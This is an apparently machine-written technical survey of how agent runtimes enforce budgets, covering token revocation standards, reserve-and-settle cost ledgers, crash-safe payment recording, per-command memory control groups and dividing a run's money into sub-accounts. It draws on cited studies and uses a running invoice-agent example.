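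With the IETF's *Token Status List (TSL)*, services check tokens against a published list instead of asking the issuer about each one. The issuer stores each token's status as bits at a numbered position in a compressed list, which services download. How long a revoked token keeps working then depends mainly on how often they download the list. The IETF's steering group approved the document on June 4, 2026, and a week later the editors were waiting for input from its authors. During the review, Orie Steele objected that an earlier version recommended but did not require rejecting a token whose position lies outside the list, even though its status can't be known. He withdrew his formal objections after the authors agreed to changes.

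*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that a security team could send as soon as it detects a break-in. The request would cancel all of a user's tokens and make the user log in again. This works well for agents only if each has its own identity. If the invoice agent runs under the finance manager's account, the request would also log her out and stop any other agent using her account.

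Other standards push revocation notices to services. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains widely used login standards, approved the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) and the Shared Signals Framework for sending security events between systems. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines events that let the receiving service reduce the access of "human or robotic users" and their sessions without waiting for a token to expire. In Parakhin's terms this is a pushed revocation, so the limit is the agent's speed multiplied by the delivery delay, provided the service acts on the event immediately.

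*Why CAEP matters now* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) lists Google, Apple, IBM and Okta among CAEP's adopters. Tulshibagwale co-wrote the standard and is chief technology officer of SGNL, which he also lists as an adopter. His list doesn't establish that any of these companies uses CAEP events to cut off AI agents.

Products from different companies also need to use the standard in the same way, and a separate interoperability profile is meant to ensure this. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the public review of that profile began on July 27, 2026. Because of reviewers' comments, the working group decided on September 15 to revise the text and restart the review, with 15 days inside the group followed by another 60 days in public. Even if the revisions had taken no time, those reviews and a two-week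 vote would have lasted until mid-December.

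## Reserving a budget before a call and settling it afterwards

A budget limits what a hijacked agent can spend before a revocation takes effect, but the budget can also act too late. Microsoft makes this point about monthly caps in an August 2026 description of TokenOps, its system for controlling the cost of each agent run. A monthly cap on an API key relies on a total known only after the calls have happened, so a run may overspend and finish before the cap applies.

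Checking the total after every call is faster but still lets one call too many through. Suppose a run has a $2.00 cap on model calls and has spent $1.99. Because the run is under its cap, the runtime sends the next call. That call costs $0.36, but the cost is known only when the call returns, so the run ends at $2.35. If ten sub-agents each send a call at that moment, the run can exceed its cap by about the cost of ten calls.

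Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested five common limits on an agent that keeps retrying a failing step, under a two-cent cap. Three limited the number of steps, in the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. The other two, a budget callback and the LiteLLM proxy (a server that relays model calls), added up dollars after each call. All five overshot the cap in all 30 of their runs, while Khan's own tool, which checks before each call, never did. Khan had turned off the model's randomness, so the 30 runs were nearly identical and amount to one clear demonstration. In a better test of 160 runs with varying randomness, the tool never overshot and never wrongly refused a call.

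Step limits did especially badly because they don't measure spending. In a similar test with a cap of about half a cent, they overshot it by as much as 1,395%.

### Reserve, dispatch, settle

To enforce a cap before the money is gone, the runtime can treat each call like a hotel booking with a deposit:

1. It works out the most the call could cost, which is the input tokens at the input price plus the full output limit at the output price.
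2. It reserves that amount in the ledger, the runtime's record of what each run has reserved and spent. If the amount doesn't fit, it doesn't send the call.
3. It dispatches the call.
4. It settles the reservation by replacing it with the observed cost, and the difference goes back into the budget.

Suppose a model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and a run with a $2.00 cap has $0.30 left. Its next call would send 40,000 tokens of context, costing $0.12, and could generate up to 16,000 tokens, costing $0.24. The worst case is $0.36, so the runtime has to refuse the call or lower its output limit. The $0.18 left after input covers 12,000 output tokens, so the runtime can lower the limit to that and reserve the whole $0.30. If the model then writes 4,000 tokens, the call costs $0.18 and settlement returns $0.12.

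This run is nearly over anyway, because the next call would send at least 44,000 tokens, which cost $0.132 at full price. Providers charge less for cached parts of a prompt (a tenth of the normal price at Anthropic, according to Khan), so the call would probably fit under the cap. But a cache can miss, so a runtime that must never exceed its cap has to reserve the full price.

Reservations matter most when calls overlap. Suppose two sub-agents both read that the run has $0.30 left, and each is about to make a call that may cost $0.20. Each call fits by itself, so both go out, and the run can end up $0.10 over its cap. With reservations, the first call leaves $0.10 available, so the second has to wait or shrink. *Agent libOS* distinguishes a preflight check, which rejects a call that can't fit but holds no quota, from a durable reservation, which does hold quota. The ledger also has to check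 the balance and subtract the reservation in one indivisible step, or two calls could still both pass the check before either reservation is subtracted.

The cap holds because of a simple invariant:

spent + reserved ≤ cap

The runtime accepts a reservation only if the sum of settled costs and open reservations stays within the cap. Settlement replaces the reservation with a cost that is no larger, so the sum cannot rise. Khan proves a formal version of this, assuming that the input estimate is never too low, the provider stops at the output limit, prices do not change during the run, and the provider reports usage correctly.

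Providers don't always report usage correctly. Khan cites four bug reports about missing or wrong usage data in the framework Pydantic AI. When a program cancels a response partway through, the final usage figure may never arrive. In Khan's simulation of a provider that reported half the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over their cap. When the provider reported a fifth, all of them did, by 138% on average. Correcting the ledger against the true bill every three calls cut that average to 23%, but real bills often arrive too late for this. A simpler precaution is to charge the whole reservation whenever the usage figure is missing.

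### Khan's catalogue of overruns

Khan (June 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents of such overspending in 21 agent frameworks and related projects between 2023 and 2026. In the most expensive, a single user lost about $2,150. A Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because of a loop in the step that shortens long conversations. In another framework, a single call to a model that only observed the agent's work used up to 2 million tokens.

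To find the incidents, Khan searched the public GitHub issue trackers of projects with at least 1,000 stars for terms such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "budget". Khan kept 110 of the 167 candidate threads. Of these, 63 are confirmed incidents, in which users reported overruns. In most of the other 47, maintainers acknowledge that a budget control was missing or users ask for one.

A second person then labelled the entries without seeing Khan's labels. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.84, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The least reliable distinction was between an unfixed bug and a feature request, so the figure of 63 could shift a little. Agreement on the cause of each overrun was only 0.44, so Khan's counts of causes are rough. The largest group is retry loops, with 27 of the 110 entries, and another 11 involve parallel agents that overspent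 a shared budget.

The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan partly chose projects for having reported them. Khan partly addressed this with a second sample of 20 highly starred agent projects, chosen without cost-related keywords. Twelve had similar reports, but only one person labelled them, often from a title and first comment. The catalogue also covers only popular, public projects with English-language trackers, so it omits closed products such as Cursor. It's reasonable to conclude that the problem recurs across independently written software, but not that any particular share of agents overspend.

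Khan also says that no overrun in the catalogue was caught before a user had paid for it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people rarely report a bug that a budget check stopped.

### How much to reserve

A runtime needs a close estimate of a call's cost, because reserving too little can break its cap and reserving too much makes it refuse calls it could afford. Even the input cost is hard to estimate, because providers charge by the token and the runtime may not know exactly how a provider will split a prompt into tokens.

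Khan compares three ways to estimate. The static estimator counts the bytes in the request and, for Anthropic's models, doubles the result, because a plain byte count was up to 1.88 times too low for prompts with complicated tool descriptions. The adaptive estimator is a tighter version of the byte count. The third method gets an exact token count before each call, which adds a round trip of about one to two seconds.

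The table shows the effect on a run with a $2.00 cap where each call actually costs $0.10, so 20 calls would fit. The last column is calculated from Khan's ratios.

| Estimator | Amount reserved, relative to actual cost | Added delay per call | Calls made before a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 4 to 6 times (mean 6.2, median 2.5) | None | 14, at the mean |
| Adaptive | 2.1 times (median) | None | 18 |
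| Exact token count | 1.0 to 1.1 times | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds | 19 or 20 |

When calls run one after another, over-reservation only makes the last part of the budget unusable, because each settlement returns the excess. With parallel calls, it also limits concurrency. In this example, each call holds $0.62 at the static estimator's average, so only three can run at once even though the budget would cover all 20. If the cap is smaller than one worst-case reservation, the agent can't make any calls.

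Even with an exact count of the input, the cost of a call is uncertain because nobody knows in advance how long the answer will be. The call in the earlier example would still have reserved $0.36 and cost $0.18, a ratio of two. Khan's ratios near one therefore probably come from calls whose answers nearly reached their length limits or cost little compared with the prompt.

The delay is bearable for most agents. For the invoice agent, which makes roughly 120 model calls, it adds two to three and a half minutes to the run. A runtime can avoid most of that by using the quick estimate and requesting an exact count only when the estimate exceeds the remaining budget.

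### Hidden reasoning tokens

Many current models generate long hidden reasoning before they answer, and users pay for those tokens. Khan claims that the output limit doesn't cover this reasoning, and that a reservation based on the limit therefore can't guarantee a cap. If that were true, reserve-and-settle would fail for most of the strongest models.

The providers' own documentation contradicts the claim for the two companies whose models Khan mentions most. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the output limit as a hard cap on thinking and response text combined. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a limit on all the tokens a model generates, including reasoning. A worst case based on the output limit is therefore valid for both. The limit applies to each request and doesn't cap a loop of many requests, but the runtime makes a new reservation for every request anyway.

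The mistake may come from a change in what the limit meant. Atty, an OpenAI employee, explains in *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?*, a reply on the company's forum, that the old limit applied to both the tokens billed and the tokens returned, because the two counts were equal. OpenAI's first reasoning models generated more tokens than they returned, so the company introduced a new parameter to avoid breaking programs that relied on the counts being equal. The new parameter limits billed tokens, but a developer whose program counts only the visible ones could easily conclude that the limit doesn't cover the rest.

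Khan's suggested remedy, a separate thinking budget as the main control for Anthropic's models, is also out of date. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes this budget as a target, not a strict cap. Claude 4.7 and later models return an error if a request sets it. Its replacement, an "effort" setting, is only soft guidance. Google warns that its Gemini models may also exceed their thinking budgets, and it bills thinking tokens as well as output tokens. A runtime that uses Gemini should therefore not treat the thinking budget as a worst case, and should check that the overall output limit covers thinking before relying on that limit.

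As Khan says, reasoning makes reservations much larger. On Anthropic's extended-thinking workloads, reservations were 12 to 40 times the actual cost. OpenAI recommends initially allowing at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output, which would cost $0.375 at the prices used above, more than the $0.30 left in the example. Cutting the limit to 12,000 tokens to fit the budget is risky because the model may use all of them on reasoning, and the company would then pay the full $0.30 without getting an answer. For reasoning models, refusing the call or switching to a cheaper model is usually better than lowering the limit.

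A runtime has to settle using the billed total that the provider reports, because the visible text can be a small part of it. In an example from Anthropic, 312 of 348 output tokens were thinking. A runtime that counted only the visible answer would record about a tenth of the output cost.

### One run, two budgets

A run can exceed its budget even with a correct estimate if the runtime subtracts that estimate from the wrong balance. Microsoft describes a bug it found while testing TokenOps. A research agent searched the web and passed its findings to a summariser, which ran as a separate process. The two shared a run number and a $2 cap, but each kept its own count of spending in memory. Both counts started at zero, so the run could spend $4 while every check passed. The system had passed all its tests despite this bug.

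The developers fixed this by moving the count into one shared ledger that both processes read and write. The research agent's spending is now recorded there immediately, and the summariser starts with whatever is left. If the worst case of the summariser's next call exceeds that amount, TokenOps refuses the call and halts the run before the summariser has spent anything.

The same mistake is easy to make with outside tools. A gateway such as LiteLLM usually keeps a budget for each API key or team. When one run uses several keys or providers, no gateway tracks its total. When several runs share a key, one runaway run can use up the budget of the others. The remedy is to attach the run's ID to every call, wherever it happens, and charge them all to one account.

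TokenOps offers two ways to check a shared ledger, which differ in how fresh the reading is. Under a strict read, the process asks the shared ledger before every call, which adds a network round trip, and refuses the call if it gets no answer. The default is an eventually consistent read, in which the process checks a local copy and updates the shared ledger just after the call. This check adds almost no overhead, but the local copy may be slightly out of date.

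The default allows a smaller version of the original bug. If the research agent and the summariser ran at the same time, each could approve a call before learning of the other's spending, as with the two calls that both read $0.30. The possible overshoot grows with the number of processes and the cost of each call. Strict reads are better for a cap that mustn't be exceeded, and they add little delay because a ledger lookup normally takes milliseconds and a model call takes seconds. Eventually consistent reads are good enough for warnings and for runs far below their limits. A runtime could switch to strict reads once a run has used most of its budget.

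### Steering before halting

Refusing a call that doesn't fit the budget is the simplest response, but it is often wasteful, because a run that stops at 95% of its task has spent nearly all its money and may have produced nothing useful. TokenOps therefore tries to steer a run before halting it. Steering changes the next call, for example by using a cheaper model, shortening the prompt or telling the model to finish with what it has. Halting refuses every later call in the run until a person resumes it.

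Microsoft gives the log of one test, in which a research agent received web results with missing text and prices, and kept searching because it couldn't complete the task:

1. At about 80% of the budget, TokenOps switched the agent to a cheaper model and told it to answer from what it had.
2. When the worst case of the next call no longer fitted, TokenOps cut that call's output limit.
3. When spending reached the cap, TokenOps halted the run and recorded the reason.

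Ten fixed policies govern these decisions. Some limit total cost, and others limit the number of steps, parallel calls, oversized tool results and repeated actions that make no progress. Ordinary code applies all of them because the model that is overspending shouldn't decide whether to stop. A gate doesn't consult the model about permissions for the same reason.

Across 27 trials on two kinds of agent task, TokenOps cut the average cost per run by 79%, from $0.068 to $0.014. The number of runs that finished under the cap rose from 18 to 26. If the trials were independent, chance would produce such a difference in completions only about 1% of the time, so TokenOps probably helped on these tasks. The results are much weaker evidence about other work, because the sample is small and the whole comparison cost about $2.

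The comparison was also with no cost control, so it doesn't show how much of the saving came from steering and how much a plain cap with reservations would have achieved. An agent that obeys an instruction to answer from what it has will finish under the cap, but its answer may be worse. Microsoft acknowledges that TokenOps can't judge whether a result is correct, so anyone who adopts steering should measure quality separately.

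### When nobody knows whether a call went through

To settle a reservation correctly, the runtime needs the outcome of the call. Suppose the runtime sends a $3,200 payment for invoice 18 and crashes before the bank's reply arrives. The bank may have paid the supplier, or it may never have received the request. If the runtime treats the payment as failed, it returns the $3,200 to the payment budget and tries again, and the supplier may get paid twice. If it treats the payment as successful, the invoice may stay unpaid. Model calls have the same problem on a smaller scale, since a provider may bill for an answer that never arrived.

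*Agent libOS* handles this with a protocol that records each outside action before attempting it. For the payment, it works like this:

1. **Identify.** The runtime works out exactly which account, supplier and amount the request concerns, and checks that the request could be allowed and could fit.
2. **Prepare.** In one database transaction, it checks the agent's authority again, reserves the $3,200 and one use of any capability with a use count, and records its intent to pay. Nothing has gone to the bank yet.
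3. **Recheck and dispatch.** Immediately before sending, it confirms that the capability is still valid and that the payment's details haven't changed. If the finance manager has revoked the capability since the second step, the payment stops here.
4. **Classify.** It records the outcome as committed, failed or unknown. If it can prove that it never sent the request, it cancels the intent and restores everything it reserved.
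5. **Settle.** It replaces the reservation with the observed amount. If the outcome is unknown and no better measurement exists, it charges the maximum.

The fourth step deliberately comes before the fifth. The bank has already acted by then, so a failure in the runtime's accounting can't undo the payment. If settlement fails, the reservation stays in the ledger as unsettled, which leaves the budget too low rather than too high.

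What the runtime may do after a crash depends on how far it got:

| When the runtime crashed | What it finds on restart | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before recording the intent | No record | Nothing went out, so there is nothing to repair |
| After recording the intent, before sending | An intent, with proof that sending never began | Cancels the intent and releases the $3,200 |
| After sending may have begun | An intent without a result | Marks the outcome unknown, charges the $3,200 and doesn't resend |

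In the third case, the runtime never treats a timeout or a missing reply as proof that nothing happened. It may request a receipt from the bank only if a developer has set up a way to do so for that kind of payment. Without a receipt, the outcome stays unknown until a person looks into it. The capability's single use also stays spent, so restarting the runtime doesn't let the agent pay the invoice again.

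During recovery at startup, the runtime determines what happened to outside actions before it clears up old reservations, because it may find that a request never went out and need to give back the use that the request had reserved.

This caution can stop a run before it has bought anything. If a provider's network is failing and five model calls time out after reserving $0.36 each, the runtime charges $1.80 against a $2.00 cap, though the provider may have billed nothing. The company can check the provider's bill and correct the ledger, which is much easier than recovering a duplicate payment from a supplier.

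The protocol doesn't guarantee that every payment happens exactly once, which would need the bank's cooperation. One common form is an idempotency key, a unique number that the runtime attaches to a request. The bank ignores any request whose number it has already processed, so the runtime can safely resend a request. Without such a key or a receipt, a runtime must risk either paying twice or not paying, and *Agent libOS* always risks not paying.

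The paper's evidence for the protocol comes from tests that crash the system at chosen points. In six such cases, a separate record of what the provider received confirmed that restarting never caused a duplicate request. In another test, the runtime recovered all 1,000 unfinished actions from a history of 100,000. In three trials with a live model, an agent refunded a customer through a test website, and the refund went out only once each time even though the runtime restarted during the task. These tests show that the code follows its rules, but they used local stand-ins for the providers, so they don't cover failures specific to real banks.

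*Agent libOS* makes one reservation for each model call the agent requests, even if the runtime has to retry it. In its main tests with a live model, 189 calls took 195 attempts. Each extra attempt may add to the bill, so a runtime that enforces a dollar cap should reserve budget separately for every attempt and hold each reservation until it knows what that attempt cost.

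## Separate accounts for reasoning and for tool execution

A ledger that records only model calls omits much of what it takes to process invoice 23, the 90-page scan. Reasoning about the invoice uses tokens, the provider's computing time and money. Tool execution uses network traffic to download the scan, plus processor time and a good deal of memory to turn it into text, and paying the invoice incurs a bank fee.

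Tokens, fees and processor time add up over a run, so a budget can cap the total. A tool releases its memory when it finishes, so a useful memory limit caps the amount in use at one time. A tool that takes 4 gigabytes for two seconds adds almost nothing to the bill, but if the machine doesn't have 4 gigabytes free at that moment, the operating system may kill the tool or another agent's work.

### How each phase uses a machine

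*AgentCgroup* reports measurements from 144 coding runs with Claude Code. Of these, 33 used Claude Haiku 4.5 over the internet and 111 used GLM-4.7-Flash on a local GPU. Each run had its own container with no resource limits, and the researchers sampled CPU and memory use once a second.

Reasoning took 40–45% of the total time but hardly affected memory. The agent program used a steady 185 megabytes. Almost all memory use above that came from commands that tools started, such as test suites and package installations, which pushed the total to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes before it fell back. The sharpest bursts lasted a second or two. With Haiku, 98.5% of the memory bursts (readings above 300 megabytes) occurred during tool calls, which took 28.5% of the sampled time. The pattern was weaker with GLM, with 67.3% of the bursts occurring during tool calls that took 35.8% of the time.

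In the most extreme run, on a medical-imaging library, memory peaked at 4,060 megabytes, 15.4 times the average of 264. Memory use varied much less in typical runs, but a developer has to plan for such peaks. A container limit set at the peak leaves over 90% of the memory unused most of the time, and one set near the average gets the agent killed mid-task. If a machine with 128 gigabytes reserves 2 to 4 gigabytes for each agent, it can host only 32 to 64 agents, which would use less than 36% of its processor capacity.

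A run's peak memory had little relation to its output tokens (correlation −0.14) or its number of conversation rounds (correlation below 0.11). Memory depended on what a command did, and it varied by a factor of 13.7 among shell commands. Running time was easier to predict, as its correlation with the number of rounds was 0.57 to 0.82.

### A control group for each command

Linux can put a set of processes into a control group and limit what the whole group uses. Containers normally have one such group each. AgentCgroup gives every shell command its own group inside the agent's group:

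1. A wrapper around the shell intercepts the command and creates a temporary control group for it.
2. The agent may declare whether it expects the command to need a lot of memory or a little, and the wrapper turns this into a soft limit.
3. If the command exceeds its limit, code in the operating system's kernel slows its requests for memory and can then freeze it, which preserves the agent's work.
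4. If the command fails anyway, the wrapper adds a message to its output that gives the peak memory and suggests a smaller job, such as running fewer tests.
5. When the command ends, the wrapper records its peak memory and duration and deletes the group.

After the last step, a runtime can settle a tool call, just as it can settle a model call once it has the provider's usage figure.

To test the design, the researchers replayed the recorded memory use of three agents at 50 times normal speed. The agents' peaks added up to about 1,233 megabytes, but only 1,100 were available. Without the new controls, the operating system killed one of the agents. With them, the kernel slowed the two low-priority agents so that all three could finish, and the high-priority agent took only 2.8% longer. In another test with 1,300 megabytes, the controls cut the 95th-percentile delay for the high-priority agent's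 memory requests by 29%, from 71 to 50 milliseconds. The tests were small and replayed recordings instead of running a live model, so they don't show whether agents declare their needs accurately or make good use of the failure messages.

### Waiting before a tool starts

Slowing a tool can also spoil its result, as Li, Li and colleagues argue in *TideSand* (November 2026). Suppose an agent is timing versions of a program to find a faster one. If another agent's tests take half the processor during one timing, the first agent may discard an improvement because it looked slow. Li and colleagues say a tool call has fidelity when it takes the same time and returns the same result as it would on a machine with all the promised resources.

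TideSand therefore makes tool calls wait. A proxy between the agent and the model holds back any response that contains a shell command until the machine has enough free processor capacity. The agent can't distinguish this delay from a slow model, and the command runs at full speed once released. To estimate how much capacity a command needs, TideSand takes the highest processor use among the agent's last three heavy calls. If that is at least half the agent's limit, it reserves the whole limit. It releases the command only if the total of measured use, reservations for commands released in the last ten seconds, and the new reservation is at most 70% of the processor cores. Counting the recent releases prevents the same kind of error as two sub-agents reading the same $0.30 balance and both spending it.

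TideSand also moves the memory of idle agents to disk when the machine is nearly full and restores it before their next tool call. When it fails to predict a spike, it can return the agent to a saved state and run the command later, which it did for fewer than 0.5% of calls.

Li and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two models on three benchmarks. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as reserving each agent's full allowance for its entire run, at similar fidelity. They also rescored identical solutions to 32 tasks from AlgoTune, a benchmark on speeding up algorithms. Simply overbooking the machine changed the scores by 77% on average, compared with 4% under TideSand and 1% for a repeat run on an uncrowded machine. The standard deviation for overbooking was 278%, so a few tasks probably account for much of the 77%, but so wide a spread is still a problem for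 an agent that relies on the scores.

AgentCgroup did poorly as a baseline. Between 52% and 84% of its tool calls kept their normal speed, which was 9 to 42% below TideSand's fidelity. The comparison is partly unfair because AgentCgroup deliberately slows tools to keep agents alive. Li and colleagues also tested their own port of AgentCgroup, which controlled the whole container because it couldn't create a control group for each command.

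A runtime's accounts should record the time a call spends waiting separately from the time it spends running. If a crowded machine makes an agent wait ten minutes, the delay shouldn't use up the tool's time limit.

### The argument for separate accounts

The argument goes as follows:

1. Reasoning and tool execution use different scarce resources, measured in different units.
2. A cap on one of them doesn't bound the other.
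3. The components that enforce caps can't see everything. A model gateway such as LiteLLM counts tokens but not the effects of tools.
4. The runtime therefore needs a limit for each resource, enforced by a component that can measure it.

The near-zero correlation between tokens and memory is good evidence for the first two steps. A 40-token command can start a test suite that runs for an hour, and an agent can reason for 50,000 tokens without calling any tool. Reasoning and tool use aren't completely independent, though, because each round of tool calls needs a model call to request it. A cap on model calls therefore also limits the number of rounds.

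A blog post on tianpan.co, *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped*, describes what goes wrong when the gateway is the only check. Suppose the invoice agent has a budget of 3 million tokens and has used 2.95 million:

1. The gateway sees that the agent is under its cap and lets the next model call through.
2. The model reads a context of 60,000 tokens and requests three payments of $4,000.
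3. The gateway adds up the tokens and finds that the agent is over its cap.
4. The runtime makes all three payments.
5. The runtime prepares the next model call, and the gateway refuses it.

The company has paid $12,000 after the token budget ran out, and the agent can't read the bank's replies or finish the reconciliation. The post has no measurements, but product documentation confirms that some products check limits in this order. According to Docker's *Budget* guide, its agent runtime checks limits only between turns and doesn't interrupt a tool that has already started. Pydantic AI, an agent framework, checks token limits after each model response and can stop the run before acting on that response.

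Reserving the worst-case token use before each model call prevents the overrun, but the run may still have too few tokens left to read the replies. The model call might barely fit within the token budget, leave 5,000 tokens and request the same three payments. The payments may be valid, so the runtime should check them against the payment budget. Before sending any payment, it should also check that enough tokens remain for another model call to read the results.

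This argument shows that each resource needs its own limit, but not that a run needs separate monetary budgets for reasoning and tools. Most of the objections are about the monetary budgets.

### Money is common to both

A company pays for tokens, computing and bank fees in the same currency and mostly cares about the total. Some economists of AI even treat the token itself as the currency. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen et al., 2026) describes tokens as both a medium of exchange and a unit of account for agents.

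Tokens work badly as a common unit once tools cost a significant amount of money. Li and colleagues ran three OpenAI models at maximum effort on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The containers' processors and memory made up 16.4% of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna. A token budget would not have covered about three-quarters of the spending on the Luna runs.

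A single spending limit for the whole run makes sense, because every resource whose use adds up over time can be measured in dollars. The run still needs a separate memory limit, because a brief spike in memory use can crash another agent while costing almost nothing.

### Fixed shares can strand money

Suppose a run has $10, with $7 for reasoning and $3 for tools. If the task needs $8 of reasoning and $1 of tools, the run fails with $2 left in the tool account. A shared budget avoids this, but one activity can then use up money that another needs.

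Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, tested a single token budget shared by planning and execution, where execution means a model editing code and running tests. Because the budget covers only tokens, the study bears on how to divide a reasoning account. They gave two models 40 software problems, mostly from the Django web framework, with three attempts each. In some runs the model started work directly, and in others it first wrote a plan, with or without seeing the problem description. The shared budget was 12,000 or 24,000 tokens, and each piece of text counted against it once, when it first entered the context.

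| Experiment and workflow | Solved with 12,000 tokens | Solved with 24,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no plan | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| First experiment, plan without seeing the problem | 36.2% | 51.2% |
| Second experiment, no plan | 55.4% | 52.9% |
| Second experiment, plan without seeing the problem | 29.2% | Not run |
| Second experiment, plan after seeing the problem | 45.6% | 82.5% |

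With a budget of 12,000 tokens, planners that saw the problem used 9,256 tokens on average. Only 173 of those 240 runs reached execution, and 66 of the other 67 failed because planning had used up the budget. Runs without a plan needed about 5,600 tokens in total. Planning therefore took tokens that execution needed, but with a budget of 24,000 tokens the same workflow beat direct work by 30 percentage points.

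These results favour reserving a minimum number of tokens for execution over a fixed split. An even split of the 12,000 tokens would have protected execution but cut many plans short. Runs without a plan gained nothing from the larger budget, so any share set aside for planning would have been wasted on them. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't test a minimum, and they treat the second experiment as supporting evidence because one missing result out of 1,200 broke their completeness rule. The missing result can't explain a 30-point gap, but two models and mostly Django tasks are a narrow base for a general rule.

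### More reasoning can save or cause tool calls

An agent that reasons longer may go straight to the right file or may think of more things to check. A developer who looks at each account separately could cut reasoning to save money but end up raising the total cost.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, ran the model Kimi-K3 on the same tasks from four benchmarks at four levels of reasoning effort:

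| Change in effort | Change in tokens | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None to low | 1.48 million fewer | Slightly higher |
| Low to high | 0.99 million more | 69.7% to 78.4% |
| High to maximum | 0.80 million more | No measurable gain |

Turning reasoning off was a poor way to save tokens. On two of the benchmarks, the model then wrote about 12 times as many tokens in its replies and tool calls as it did at low effort. Some of these tokens were probably reasoning that had moved into the replies, since the model interpreted tool results there more often. At higher effort, the number of turns hardly changed on customer-service tasks but rose on coding tasks, so extra reasoning on coding tasks also led to more actions.

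The two accounts are therefore linked, and a developer should choose the effort level based on the total resources used per solved task. Zeng and colleagues still suggest separate controls for reasoning and visible output, because waste in the two changed differently as effort rose. They tested effort on only one model and counted tokens, not processor time, so how effort affects the processor time used by tools remains unknown.

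### Should the model divide the budget?

Fixed shares would be unnecessary if models were good at dividing a shared budget. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this by giving models six problems at once under one budget. It has 50 such contests each in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. Each model got either 20% or 80% of the resources it used without a limit. Half of the tests limited output tokens, and the other half let the model use tools and limited its number of actions.

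Wang and colleagues also used each model's attempts at the same problems one at a time to calculate the best division of the budget. This division scored higher than the model did in 71 of 72 combinations of model, setting, budget and subject, and tied in the other. However, it relies on hindsight, because a live agent doesn't know in advance which problems it will solve.

Splitting the budget equally across problems is a fairer baseline. With the looser budget and no tools, it beat the model's own division for three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, or four according to its results. This comparison still favours the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any recorded attempt succeeded within the problem's equal share. With the tight budget, equal shares were useless for GPT-5.5, which would have had 38 tokens per mathematics problem.

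The models also adapted little as they worked. In the tests with tools, the runtime displayed the remaining budget, yet two of the six models never changed their strategy substantially in response to new evidence. It might help to make the agent look at every problem before using more of the budget on any of them. Wang and colleagues tried that rule on three models, with and without a limit on repeated checks. At least one version beat the model's own division of the budget in six of nine cases, but neither version was best across all subjects.

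The contests are indirect evidence because they divide a budget among problems, not between reasoning and tools. They are still a good reason not to let the model control the split, and they suggest that a rule written for one kind of work may do badly on another.

### Sub-accounts under one ceiling

A sensible compromise is to give a run one dollar ceiling, divide it into sub-accounts and let the runtime move money between them. Suppose the invoice run may cost $20, separately from the $60,000 it may pay to suppliers:

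| Sub-account | Starting limit | Pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | $12 | Model calls |
| Tools | $4 | Computing, paid services and bank fees |
| Unassigned | $3 | Transfers to either of the accounts above |
| Cleanup | $1 | Closing the run |

Each call's reservation must fit within the call's sub-account. A transfer between sub-accounts lowers one limit by exactly as much as it raises another, so the four limits always add up to $20 and total spending stays within the ceiling.

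The runtime should decide on transfers using evidence it can check. If the agent has reconciled 30 of the 40 invoices and its reasoning budget is running low, the runtime can move $2 from the unassigned money. If the agent has spent $12 on three invoices, the runtime should ask a person. The model may request a transfer, but its explanation shouldn't count as evidence, just as it doesn't when the runtime decides whether to keep a grant open. The runtime should never move money between the budgets for supplier payments and model calls.

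Limits on memory and running time stay outside this table, since money can't buy a machine more memory in the middle of a command.

If the tool account runs out, the agent can still reason, so it can report which invoices remain. If the reasoning account runs out, the agent can't choose another action, and the run has to stop even if the tool account is full. In that case, the cleanup account covers a last model call that reads outstanding results and writes a handover, as well as commands that delete temporary files.

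The reserve has to grow with the context. At the earlier prices ($3 and $15 per million input and output tokens), a final call with 2,000 tokens of output costs $0.21 with 60,000 tokens of context and $0.39 with 120,000. The runtime should recalculate the cost of the final call at every step and stop ordinary work while the reserve still covers it. Ordinary code can do much of the cleanup, such as listing the payments that went out, without a model.

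### Costs that are hard to assign

Two labels on each cost solve most of the difficult cases. One names the resource used, which determines the account. The other names the call that caused the cost, so that a developer can find expensive tools. For invoice 23 the entries look like this:

| Cost | Account | Caused by |
|---|---|---|
| A minute of processing | Tools | Opening the scan |
| The scan's text, at every step that reads it | Reasoning | Opening the scan |
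| The bank's fee | Tools | Paying the invoice |
| The amount paid to the supplier | Payment budget | Paying the invoice |

Sub-agents are harder to account for because the parent's loop calls a sub-agent like any other tool. *AgentCgroup* recorded sub-agent calls as tool time. They averaged about 18 seconds and made up 17.3% of Haiku's tool time, though the sub-agents probably spent much of it reasoning. A runtime should charge a sub-agent's model calls to reasoning and its commands to tools, and count both toward the parent's ceiling. Developers also need to check which reported figures include sub-agents. In Anthropic's toolkit, the total cost and the breakdown by model do, but the "usage" field counts only the top-level agent.

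A tool may itself call a model, as the program that reads the 90-page scan might do to turn page images into text. If it uses the company's own account with a model provider, the tokens belong under reasoning, and the calls need the run's ID like any other model calls. If an outside service does the work and charges per page, the runtime can record only the fee, which belongs under tools. The same work can therefore be counted in either account, so a developer could get around a token cap by moving the reading to a paid service. The dollar ceiling covers both accounts. Some costs can still go uncounted when a company runs its own model, because Docker's software displays a warning but treats a model without a known price as free unless the developer sets one.

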